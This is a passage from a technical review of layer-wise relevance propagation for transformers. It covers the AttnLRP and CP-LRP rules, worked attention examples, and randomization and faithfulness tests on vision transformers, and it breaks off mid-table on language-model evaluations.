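$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_m R(A_{jm})\Big)$$

This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. The bracket is positive when a weight received more relevance than its size would suggest. The logits are themselves products, $Z_{ji} = \sum_r Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt d$, so queries and keys again get half each. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write this step out as

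$$R(Q_{jr}) = \frac12\sum_i \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt d}{Z_{ji}}\,R(Z_{ji}), \qquad R(K_{ir}) = \frac12\sum_j \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt d}{Z_{ji}}\,R(Z_{ji})$$

You et al. describe the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance at each step. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) points out that the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. This follows from the formula, since the relevances of the logits generally don't add up to those of the attention weights, and the constant term absorbs the difference. Achtibat et al. accept this because the bias of a linear layer absorbs relevance in the same way.

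Both methods treat LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant, so dividing by it passes relevance on unchanged. They use the epsilon rule for subtracting the mean and for the learned scale and shift. Ali and colleagues introduced this as a practical fix, while Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a linear approximation around the zero vector instead of the token's actual vector. The rule does not account for how a very large entry shrinks all the others during normalization.

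In the MLP, the linear layers use the epsilon or gamma rule, and relevance passes unchanged through the activation function because each output has only one input. Early implementations of LRP for transformers left this part out. Some language models multiply two branches inside the MLP, and AttnLRP also splits the relevance of that product equally between them. A residual connection adds the copied entry $x$ and the correction $f$, which receive shares $x/(x+f)$ and $f/(x+f)$ of the relevance under the epsilon rule.

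Arras and colleagues prove that all of these relevance scores can be computed as gradient times input on a slightly modified network. For CP-LRP with the epsilon rule, the software treats the attention weights, the standard deviations and the ratio of output to input at each activation function as constants during the backward pass. For AttnLRP, it lets the gradient pass through the attention weights and halves it at each product. These modifications don't change the network's outputs. This implementation ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on a small BERT model and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

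Once those quantities are constant, the rest of the transformer is linear apart from its biases. The equivalence therefore means that CP-LRP with the epsilon rule is gradient times input on a linear network that matches the transformer's output on one particular input.

### One attention step with two tokens

Suppose there are two tokens, and each query, key and value is a single number, so $\sqrt d = 1$. We update token 1, whose query is 1. The keys are 1.6 and 0.5, so the logits are too, and the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 2 and 0, so the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. This output receives a relevance of 1.5 from the layer above.

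CP-LRP assigns all of the relevance to token 1's value. AttnLRP assigns 0.75 to that value and 0.75 to the weight on token 1. The two logits then receive 1.6 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.3 and 0.5 × (0 − 0.25 × 0.75) = −0.094, and each passes half of its relevance to its key and half to the query.

| Part | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 1.5 | 0.750 |
| Value of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
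| Query of token 1 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Key of token 1 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | −0.047 |
| Constant part of the softmax | 0 | 0.544 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Token 2 lowers the output. Without it, token 1 would attend only to itself and the output would be 2. CP-LRP gives token 2 zero relevance because it propagates relevance only through the values, and token 2's value is 0. AttnLRP gives token 2 a small negative relevance, which has the right sign.

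However, the sign of a key's relevance can change even when the head's behavior doesn't. If we subtract 1 from both keys, the logits become 0.6 and −0.5. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the weights and the output stay the same, but the relevance of token 2's key changes from −0.047 to 0.047. The new sign is still coherent, because AttnLRP in effect compares each logit with zero, and a logit of −0.5 draws less attention than a logit of 0 would.

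AttnLRP also fails to credit the queries and keys when attention is very sharp. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the softmax rule assigns zero relevance to every logit, even though the queries and keys determined which token that was. The constant term absorbs half of the head's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues note this failure, and add that the value path still carries relevance through attention.

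Similarly, when the random queries and keys in a randomized head are small, the logits and their relevance are near zero. AttnLRP then gives the values half the relevance that CP-LRP would and gives the queries and keys almost none. So we should expect the two methods to move relevance between tokens in much the same way in layers with small random weights.

### Epsilon for text, gamma for images

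AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in the linear layers of language models. In vision transformers, it uses the gamma rule in the convolutional layer that embeds the patches and in the linear layers of the MLPs, but not inside attention. Achtibat and colleagues chose different rules because maps for vision transformers were visibly noisy and maps for language models weren't. They attribute the noise to gradient shattering and suggest, without testing it, that the problem may be milder for text because tokens are discrete.

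Their version of the gamma rule also resolves the ambiguity about negative activations. It gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. For example, if a neuron's contributions are 1, 2 and −4, its output is −1. With γ = 1, the rule doubles the −4, and the shares of relevance are −0.2, −0.4 and 1.6. If the rule favoured positive contributions instead, the denominator would be zero at γ = 1/3, because the positive contributions would add up to 4 and cancel the −4.

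Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, using 3,200 ImageNet images. They removed parts of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's score. A larger area indicates greater faithfulness. One of the methods tested, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly masked copies of the image.

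| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 |

Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised CP-LRP's result by 3.53, and the full AttnLRP method added only 0.13 more. Nearly all of the improvement on this vision transformer therefore came from the gamma rule, which already existed for convolutional networks. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. Applying the z+ rule to the softmax is slightly more faithful but takes more computation.

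The gamma rule approaches the z+ rule as γ grows, so it brings back the same problem. A faithfulness test of this kind may not reveal the problem, as the results for SplitLRP showed. Achtibat and colleagues say that γ needs tuning for each model and data set. A randomization result for "AttnLRP on a vision transformer" therefore means little unless the value of γ is reported.

### What rank-one collapse predicts

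The collapse theorem requires matrices without negative entries, so it doesn't apply when every layer uses the epsilon rule, as in language models, because the backward matrices then have entries of both signs. In that case, CP-LRP is the gradient of a linear network multiplied by the input, and gradients in wide networks hardly collapse at ordinary depths. Its signed maps should therefore change soon after the cascade begins, unless something other than collapse keeps them stable.

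For vision transformers, the prediction depends on γ. At small values, many shares in the MLP are still negative. At very large values, a neuron passes relevance only to inputs whose contributions have the same sign as its output. The shares are then between 0 and 1, so the MLP's matrices become non-negative. For the 768-entry vectors in ViT-B-16, the rough estimate for the z+ rule is that each layer multiplies the difference between two relevance vectors by about 0.06, so two such layers in a row would remove more than 99 percent of it.

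But an MLP processes each token separately, so a collapse there, as in a 1-by-1 convolution, fixes only how relevance divides among a token's features. Relevance moves between tokens only in attention, where shares along the value path can still be positive or negative even if γ is infinite. So the theorem doesn't cover the whole chain, and only an experiment can show how much the later layers still matter.

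A collapse is more worrying in ViT-B-16 because the model computes its class scores from a single extra token, which attends to the image patches. All the relevance therefore starts at that token, whichever class we explain, and only its division among the token's features differs between classes. If the first MLPs that the relevance passes through erased that difference, the map would be the same for every class. Models that average the final vectors of all patches are partly protected, because the output layer can assign different amounts of relevance to different patches from the start.

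### What the residual connection changes

The estimate of 99 percent leaves out the residual connection, which carries relevance around the MLP. The two-neuron matrix from the earlier example, which multiplies the difference between the maps for "cat" and "dog" by 0.3, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a block sends half of its relevance through this matrix and half straight down. Then the backward matrix is

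$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0.2\\0.15&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and it multiplies the difference by (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The table shows what remains after 12 blocks, the depth of ViT-B-16, for several residual shares. This is the author's own illustration, not a measurement.

| Share on the residual path | Factor per block | Difference left after 12 blocks |
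|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

The matrices are still non-negative, so the maps would eventually collapse in a deep enough network. But at 12 blocks, the residual path can determine whether a map is the same for every class or keeps almost half of the difference. Real residual shares vary from entry to entry and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, an entry of 2 with a correction of −1 gets shares of 2 and −1.

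The residual path also has the opposite effect on a randomization test, because it sends relevance back to the same position whatever the block's weights are. Suppose an image has two patches and relevance (0.9, 0.1) arrives at the top of a block with random weights. If half of the relevance goes through the residual path and the attention branch spreads the rest evenly between the patches, the result is (0.7, 0.3). With 90 percent on the residual path, the first patch still has more relevance after 12 random blocks, at about (0.61, 0.39).

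So the residual connection can make a map more sensitive to the later layers by slowing the collapse, but it can also make the map less sensitive to them by returning relevance to where it was. As Binder and colleagues argued for ResNet-34, this lower sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault.

The second effect should be weaker in models with a class token. In these models, the residual path runs from the output to the class token's initial vector, which is the same for every image, so relevance reaches a patch only through an attention layer. If that layer has small random weights, it attends about equally to all patches, and the residual path below it preserves this even spread instead of the original pattern. The same test could therefore give different results on two vision transformers for reasons unrelated to the saliency method.

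### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that LRP methods for transformers had left it out of the attribution. Many models add a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$ before the first block. If we report only the embedding's relevance, the share of $P_i$ goes missing and the map no longer sums to the output. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of token and position, and gives the position

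$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(P_i+E_i)$$

entry by entry. An embedding entry of 0.6 and a position entry of 0.2 would split the relevance 3 to 1. The rule works equally well for learned position vectors and for fixed ones made from sines and cosines.

Llama and many other language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The rotation happens in every block, so PA-LRP collects positional relevance separately in each one. It takes the relevance that AttnLRP gives to the rotated queries and keys, assigns half of each to the rotation, and adds the two halves. This method can't work with CP-LRP, which gives queries and keys no relevance.

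Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for positional encodings inside attention conserve relevance. But since they build on AttnLRP, the whole attention step can conserve relevance only if we count the relevance that the softmax's constant term absorbs. They also discard all negative relevance when they combine the embedding and position parts into one number per token. If the embedding entry is 0.6 and the position entry is −0.2, a relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5, and the final map keeps only the 1.5. The final map therefore doesn't conserve relevance, and it can't show that a token counts against the output.

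In the reported results, PA-LRP outperforms AttnLRP on both text and images, and positional relevance alone sometimes beats the usual methods. Positional relevance is also another part of the map that may survive a randomization test. The cascade can randomize a learned table of position vectors in its last step, but sine and cosine vectors and rotations have no weights to randomize, so some of the pattern in a PA-LRP map could remain even in a fully random model. Discarding the signs would make this harder to detect, just as absolute values hid the changes in gradient times input.

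### Rules for operations instead of layers

AttnLRP's original software replaces the backward computation of every layer in the network, so each new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to single operations such as additions and multiplications. Deep learning libraries already record these operations as a graph when they run a model, so that they can compute gradients. DynamicLRP extends each node with the information LRP needs. It then moves backward from the output, normally processing a node once all the relevance from the operations above it has arrived.

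When a node cannot pass relevance on immediately, DynamicLRP sends down a placeholder called a promise. Each node that receives a promise records how to repeat its forward computation and how to distribute relevance, then passes the promise on. Once DynamicLRP can resolve the promise, it uses these records to complete the postponed steps.

This could make randomization tests easier to compare, because one program could compute maps for a convolutional network and a transformer with the same rules. It also makes the maps depend on how the model is coded. LayerNorm may appear in the graph as one operation or as a subtraction, a square root and a division. In the second case, both inputs to the division depend on the token. An LRP rule that split relevance equally between them, as AttnLRP does for products, would send relevance into the standard deviation, which CP-LRP and AttnLRP deliberately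 hold constant.

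## Randomization tests on vision transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures how much a vision transformer's relevance maps depend on its trained weights. It applies the same randomization test to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and compares methods including AttnLRP. The results require some care to interpret, because the test leaves part of the transformer trained and the outcome depends heavily on the similarity measure.

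### The same test on three networks

The researchers used three networks trained on ImageNet and 565 photographs from 50 of its classes. They applied cascading randomization to the convolutional and linear layers. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution whose spread depends on the number of inputs to the layer (Kaiming initialization, a standard starting point for training). The published similarities are for the end of the cascade, when all of these layers are random.

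The tests measured similarity by the Spearman correlation of absolute scores and the correlation between HOG features. SSIM was left out because Binder and colleagues had shown that activation scales survive randomization and can keep similarity high, but that argument applies just as much to the other two measures.

The table shows the methods run on all three networks, along with AttnLRP. LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into about 80 regions of similar colour, called superpixels. They hide different combinations of these regions and fit a simple model to the network's outputs, without using its weights or activations.

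| Method | VGG-16, Spearman | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, Spearman | ResNet-50, HOG | ViT-B/16, Spearman | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
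| LRP, gamma rule | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| AttnLRP | – | – | – | – | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | constant map | constant map | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | constant map | constant map | 0.131 | 0.867 |

The alpha-beta rule is the only version of LRP with the same settings on all three networks. On the transformer, it holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. Its Spearman similarity is 0.299 on VGG-16, 0.217 on ResNet-50 and 0.454 on ViT-B/16, where it is the highest of any method. But the plain gradient's similarity is close to zero on both VGG-16 and the transformer, so we can't conclude that maps in general are less sensitive to the weights on transformers.

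The results in the epsilon and gamma rows aren't comparable across networks. For each network, the researchers picked the settings whose maps best matched the outline of the object on 50 other images. For the gamma rule, this gave γ = 0.25 on VGG-16 and γ = 2 on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They also applied the gamma rule to all linear layers of the transformer, but on the convolutional networks they combined it with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and a special rule for the pixels.

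AttnLRP used γ = 0.05 in the linear layers, γ = 0.25 in the patch embedding layer, and a stabilizer of 0.25 in attention. Its maps changed more than the epsilon rule's and much more than the alpha-beta rule's, by both Spearman and HOG similarity. Among the LRP versions, only the gamma rule had a lower Spearman similarity than AttnLRP, but its HOG similarity was higher.

On ResNet-50, the gamma rule kept the most rank structure of the LRP versions, but Integrated Gradients and LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, kept more (LayerCAM scored 0.266). The randomized ResNet-50 is also a poor test case because it had in effect stopped responding to the image. Hiding superpixels no longer changed its output, so LIME and KernelSHAP returned constant maps, which the paper counts as a similarity of zero. A faithful map for such a network would be zero everywhere, but the other methods still produced patterns.

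### Weights that the test left trained

The randomized transformer kept its trained LayerNorm parameters, position vectors and class token, as well as the trained projections that compute the queries, keys and values. In ViT-B/16, these projections contain 12 × 3 × 768² weights, or about 21 million, a quarter of the model. The software stores each block's three projections together in a form that a search for linear layers would miss, which is probably why the test did not randomize them. The appendix is inconsistent, though, because another passage says that the map test did randomize them in the last block.

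Part of the attention calculation therefore stayed the same. In the first block, the class token's query depends only on the class token, its position vector, LayerNorm and the query projection. These all kept their trained values, so the query is identical in the trained and randomized networks for every image. But the keys changed, because the patch vectors came from a random embedding layer.

This surviving attention doesn't seem to explain why the alpha-beta maps changed so little. The paper also tested attention rollout, which uses only attention weights, and its maps kept a Spearman similarity of just 0.120. Maps from Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), which combines attention weights with gradients, had a similarity of −0.009.

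The residual connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the random weights were not small. For a layer with 768 inputs, their standard deviation was about 0.05, enough to double the variance of a standardized vector. ViT-B/16 also has a class token, which weakens the effect of the residual path.

### Brightness inside each patch

The similarity more likely comes from the last step of the backward pass, from the patch vectors to the pixels. This step multiplies by the pixel's value, as gradient times input does, so the maps before and after randomization share the factor $|x|$. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input and kept a similarity of 0.272 on the transformer, while the gradient and SmoothGrad, which lack this factor, were near zero. The formula for two unrelated maps multiplied by the same image, $V_x/(V_x+V_u)$, gives a correlation of 0.272 when $V_x$ is only 0.37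 times $V_u$.

The effect should be particularly strong for the alpha-beta rule. A pixel contributes to all 768 entries of its patch's vector. Suppose the weights $w_{ij}$ are random and the positive and negative contributions to each entry have the same total size $S$. With α = 2 and β = 1, the relevance of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{|x_i|}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{768} |w_{ij}|\,s_{ij}\,R_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 2 if the contribution $x_iw_{ij}$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Both signs are equally likely, so the average of $|w_{ij}|s_{ij}$ is positive, and a sum over many entries varies little from pixel to pixel. If all 768 entries have the same relevance, the sum varies by about 14 percent around its mean. If 100 entries share the relevance equally, it varies by about 38 percent. The map inside a patch is then close to a copy of $|x_i|$, whatever the random weights are. Under the epsilon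 rule, the corresponding sum averages zero, so it adds much more variation of its own.

This rough estimate matches the order of the two rules on the transformer, 0.454 for alpha-beta and 0.165 for epsilon. It doesn't explain the convolutional networks, where the epsilon rule kept slightly more than the alpha-beta rule. In those networks, neighbouring pixels feed partly different neurons, so the relevance that reaches them can differ, whereas all 256 pixels in a transformer patch feed the same 768 entries. Adding up the scores in each patch and ranking the 196 totals would test the explanation, because it would remove the pattern inside the patches. Random noise multiplied by the same images would be another useful baseline.

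We can't tell from the table whether the transformer's maps have rank-one collapse, because even a collapsed map changes by the end of the cascade. Collapse would appear earlier, as high similarity when only the upper blocks are randomized. For example, the gamma rule with γ = 2 is closer to the z+ rule than AttnLRP with γ = 0.05 is, so we would expect it to collapse more, but its Spearman similarity after full randomization was only 0.027.

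### Comparing routes instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the backward calculations themselves. It describes the alpha-beta rule as a random walk from the output toward the pixels, one neuron at a time. At each neuron, the walk selects either the positive or the negative contributions with equal probability, then moves to an input in that group with probability proportional to the size of its contribution. For the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4, the walk moves to the three inputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

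Each walk also has a weight, which is multiplied by 2α at a positive step and by −2β at a negative one. With α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs get 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × (−2) = −1, the same as their shares under that rule. The relevance of a pixel is the average weight of the walks that end there, times the class score. The paper calls the walk a game because a negative step gives the turn to an opposing player. A second version of the walk produces the gradient.

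The researchers then measure how much the routes differ between two networks. If $P_A(r)$ and $P_B(r)$ are the probabilities of route $r$ in networks $A$ and $B$, the Hellinger distance is

$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_r\sqrt{P_A(r)\,P_B(r)}}$$

It is 0 if every route has the same probability in both networks and 1 if the networks have no route in common. The number of routes is enormous, but each step depends only on the current neuron, so a single backward pass computes the sum exactly.

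Routes can change a lot while the map stays the same. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and two pixels, all contributions are positive, and each hidden neuron sends 70 percent of its walks to the first pixel and 30 percent to the second. This layer is fully collapsed because both hidden neurons split their relevance in the same way. In the trained network, 90 percent of walks pass through the first hidden neuron, and after randomization only 10 percent do. The map is (0.7, 0.3) both times, but the sum in the formula is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.6$, so $H$ is about 0.63.

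In the cascade, $H$ rose as soon as the first layer became random and levelled off near its value for two independently randomized networks. On ViT-B/16, that reference value is 0.956 for the alpha-beta walk and 0.958 for the gradient walk. It is below 1 because some walks in both networks stop early at the same inactive neurons. Among walks that reach the pixels, it is 1.000.

The paper takes this as evidence that the backward calculation depends on the weights and that the sensitivity disappears between the routes and the pixels. But it also says that the maps still fail and that a large $H$ doesn't make such a map adequate for debugging. This is right, because people who use a saliency method see the map and not the routes. If two different networks produce similar maps by different routes, the maps don't help users tell the networks apart.

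We should also expect a large distance $H$ after randomization almost regardless of what the map shows. $H$ ignores α and β, which affect only the weights of the walks, so it is the same for the z+ rule as for the rule with α = 5 and β = 4, although Sixt and colleagues found that these two rules collapse to very different degrees. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that the expected overlap between surviving routes shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, from the random layer up to the output. If each neuron has at most an even chance of being active, the expected overlap is below a thousandth after ten layers.

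$H$ can change even when the network's function doesn't. If we swap two hidden neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the outputs and the attribution map stay the same, but the routes now pass through neurons with different labels, so $H$ increases. The distance therefore lacks implementation invariance, and part of it may reflect how the neurons are labelled rather than what the network computes.

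It is also unclear how large a distance must be to be meaningful. For the alpha-beta walk in the trained ViT-B/16, the average distance is 0.789 between two photographs of the same class and 0.882 between two of different classes, not far below the 0.956 for two random networks. On VGG-16, the distance is already 1.000 for two photographs of the same class, so randomization can't increase it. The gradient walk shows a clearer difference on the transformer, from about 0.42 for two photographs of the same class to 0.958 for the random networks.

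The researchers also checked whether images whose routes changed more had maps that changed more. They randomized only some upper layers, which on the transformer meant the last block. The correlations across the 565 images were between −0.19 and 0.19 on all three networks. The distance between routes therefore can't replace a comparison of the maps, even as a rough guide to which maps changed more.

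### Faithfulness on the same images

The researchers measured pixel flipping on the same 565 images, with the same settings, by replacing pixels with the image's mean and tracking the class score before the softmax. The table gives the average score while the top fifth of the pixels is replaced, so lower is better. The Spearman column gives the similarity after randomization.

DAVE averages a gradient-based map over many altered copies of the image and multiplies the result by the input. TIBAV combines LRP with attention weights and their gradients. The sharpened alpha-beta rule, one of the paper's own variants, sends more of the relevance along the strongest routes.

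| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pixel flipping | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.124 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 6.64 | 0.027 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 6.88 | 0.165 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 6.97 | 0.454 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 0.010 |
| DAVE | 7.37 | 0.178 |
| Sharpened alpha-beta rule | 7.48 | 0.450 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 0.131 |
| TIBAV | 7.60 | −0.175 |
| GAE | 7.62 | −0.009 |
| LIME | 7.68 | 0.248 |
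| Integrated Gradients | 7.93 | 0.272 |
| Attention rollout | 8.06 | 0.120 |
| Gradient | 8.08 | −0.003 |

AttnLRP performs best, and its lead is statistically significant. It also leads when the researchers choose each method's settings for faithfulness instead of localization, with 6.12 against 6.40 for the gamma rule. The gamma rule without AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax comes close, as it did in the experiment by Achtibat and colleagues.

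A method's randomization result is almost unrelated to its pixel-flipping rank in this table. The gradient has the Spearman value closest to zero and the worst pixel-flipping score, while the alpha-beta rule has the highest similarity and ranks fourth on pixel flipping. Across the 14 rows, the rank correlation between the absolute Spearman value and the pixel-flipping score is about −0.12. On VGG-16 it is about −0.25, and the epsilon rule has both the highest similarity and the best pixel-flipping score. Binder and colleagues found that the two tests ranked methods in nearly opposite order on convolutional networks. The correlations here have the same sign, but with only 14 methods they are too small to distinguish from no relation.

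A map can do well on pixel flipping without depending on the later layers, as SplitLRP's results showed, and the same is true of localization. The sharpened alpha-beta rule places 71 percent of its attribution inside the object's outline, against 64 percent for AttnLRP and the gamma rule, and the paper presents this as its main practical success. Yet after randomization the rule's maps keep a Spearman similarity of 0.450, almost as high as that of the original rule's maps.

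The alpha-beta rule also does best on robustness, which the researchers measured as the largest relative change in the map across 50 noisy copies of the image. This change was 0.17 for the alpha-beta rule, 0.46 for AttnLRP and 1.29 for the gradient. A map that largely copies pixel brightness would do well on this measure for a reason that has little to do with the network.

### Ten random layers in two sizes of transformer

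The size of the transformer might also affect the result. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks and about 86 million parameters, with ViT-L/16, which has 24 blocks and about 303 million parameters. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has more than 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on a two-class task with photographs of pets.

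They re-initialized ten randomly selected layers, rather than randomizing layers in a cascade, and recomputed the maps for 32 images, repeating the experiment with three random seeds. They defined degradation as one minus the absolute correlation between the original and recomputed maps, so a higher value means that the map changed more. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which swaps a patch between images and measures how much the model's performance drops. They did not test LRP.

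Degradation was generally high for both transformers. It was higher for ViT-B/16 than for the larger ViT-L/16 with every method except Integrated Gradients, where the two were nearly equal. This difference could easily be an effect of the test design, which randomizes ten randomly chosen layers in each model. If we count six weight matrices per block plus the embedding and output layers, ViT-B/16 has 74 layers and ViT-L/16 has 146. The ten layers then affect about 7 of the 12 blocks in ViT-B/16 but only about 8 of the 24 in ViT-L/16.

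The same reasoning doesn't work for the convolutional networks in the study. Although ten layers are a smaller part of the deeper networks, ResNet-101's maps changed more than ResNet-18's with every method except Grad-CAM, and DenseNet-201's changed more than DenseNet-121's with all five methods. So either depth affects the two kinds of network differently or the choice of layers matters more than their number. A test that randomized the same fraction of each network would help show which explanation is right.

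Choosing layers at random also makes the result hard to compare with a cascade. On ViT-B/16, the ten chosen layers would include the output layer in only about 14 percent of draws, so most draws leave a trained output layer on top of a partly randomized network. Like the reversed cascade, the test can't detect a method that ignores the last layers.

### How the similarity measure decides the verdict

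The KernelSHAP results show that a similarity measure can be very misleading. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP's maps have a HOG correlation of 0.867 after randomization, the highest of all methods. But KernelSHAP computes its scores only from the network's outputs, so changes in what the network computes necessarily affect them. The HOG correlation is high because the superpixels come from the image, so their boundaries are the same in every map. KernelSHAP's Spearman correlation is 0.131, about the same as AttnLRP's.

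Neither AttnLRP nor the gamma rule is clearly better on this test, because the comparison also depends on the measure. The gamma rule looks more sensitive to the weights by Spearman correlation (0.027 against 0.124 for AttnLRP), while AttnLRP looks more sensitive by HOG (0.176 against 0.234 for the gamma rule).

Sharpening the alpha-beta rule changes one measure and hardly affects the other. On the transformer, the Spearman similarity goes from 0.454 to 0.450, while the HOG correlation drops from 0.469 to 0.310. Sharpening raises each share to a power and rescales the results to the same total. In the sharpened rule for ViT-B/16 the power is 2.5, which turns shares of 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.89 and 0.11. The larger share stays larger, so a ranking may barely change, but the contrast between neighbouring pixels does. A lower HOG correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the map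 has become more sensitive to the weights. (The researchers changed some other settings at the same time, so sharpening may not account for the whole drop.)

Negative correlations are ambiguous too. Grad-CAM++ had a Spearman correlation of −0.502 on ResNet-50, and TIBAV had −0.175 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM++ has the best result on ResNet-50 if lower values are better, but the worst if one takes the absolute value, as Cedro and Chlebus do. Taking the absolute value makes more sense, because the correlation between unrelated maps would average about zero over 565 images. A value of −0.502 means that pixels with high scores for the trained network tend to have low scores for the random one, so some common factor still shapes both maps.

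Cosine similarity has a different problem, which is clear in a small transformer for medical images. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a model with two transformer blocks, about 250,000 parameters, and no class token or position vectors. The model computes a class score for each of 196 patches and averages them to get the overall score, so the patch scores are themselves an explanation. A softmax over the patches then turns these scores into a map of positive values that sum to 1.

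Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps on four images from each of seven data sets. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which would normally suggest that the map does not depend on the weights. But the rank correlation between patches became negative, and the overlap between the highest-scoring tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 (about 2 patches out of 20) expected from two random selections. By these measures, the map had changed almost completely. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth, non-negative maps.

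The high cosine follows from the maps being nearly even. If two unrelated maps have the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

This equals 0.963 when $s$ is about 20 percent of $m$. Two maps that give every patch roughly the same score therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1, even if they highlight different patches. Maps from the z+ rule are also non-negative, so the same problem could affect them unless most of their relevance falls on a few pixels.

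The formula also casts doubt on the ranking of methods in this experiment. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. Angelakis also compared its maps using a distance defined only for non-negative values with a fixed total, so the maps must have had that form. Unrelated maps would have a cosine similarity of 0.628 if their standard deviation were 77 percent of their mean, so Integrated Gradients may differ from the model's own map mainly in being less even.

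A version of attention rollout that also uses gradients produced maps before and after randomization with a cosine similarity close to 1. It had done better than the model's own map and Integrated Gradients on several faithfulness tests, but Angelakis treats those results with caution because of this high similarity. However, the method's patch ranking and top patches changed after randomization, so the similarity may be high because the maps are fairly uniform, not because the method ignores the weights. Angelakis left LRP out of the comparison because there were no relevance-conserving rules for the model's custom attention and residual projections.

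## Relevance propagation on language models, tested without randomization

Much of the evidence for LRP on language models comes from tests that don't randomize the weights. Researchers remove tokens and measure how the output changes, check whether a map highlights the words that ought to matter, or compare the map with leave-one-out scores. These tests can show that a map is useful for a trained model, but not how much it depends on the later layers. Their results also conflict on whether AttnLRP is better than CP-LRP.

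### Removing tokens and finding answers

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP on language models, using Llama 2 7B to classify IMDB film reviews and to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. As with ViT-B-16, they measured faithfulness by the area between two curves, one for removing the most relevant tokens first and one for removing the least relevant first.

They also used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which the words that answer each question are marked. They gave the questions to Mixtral 8x7b, which routes tokens through small networks called experts, and Flan-T5-XL, which has separate parts for reading the input and writing the answer. For correct answers, they checked how often the most relevant token fell inside the marked words. They also measured overlap, which is the number of tokens that are both marked and positively relevant, divided by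 the number that are marked, positively relevant, or both.

In the table, the Llama 2 columns show the area between the curves. The other two columns show how often the top token was right, with the overlap in brackets. AtMan suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers and measures the effect on the output.

| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
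|---|---|---|---|---|
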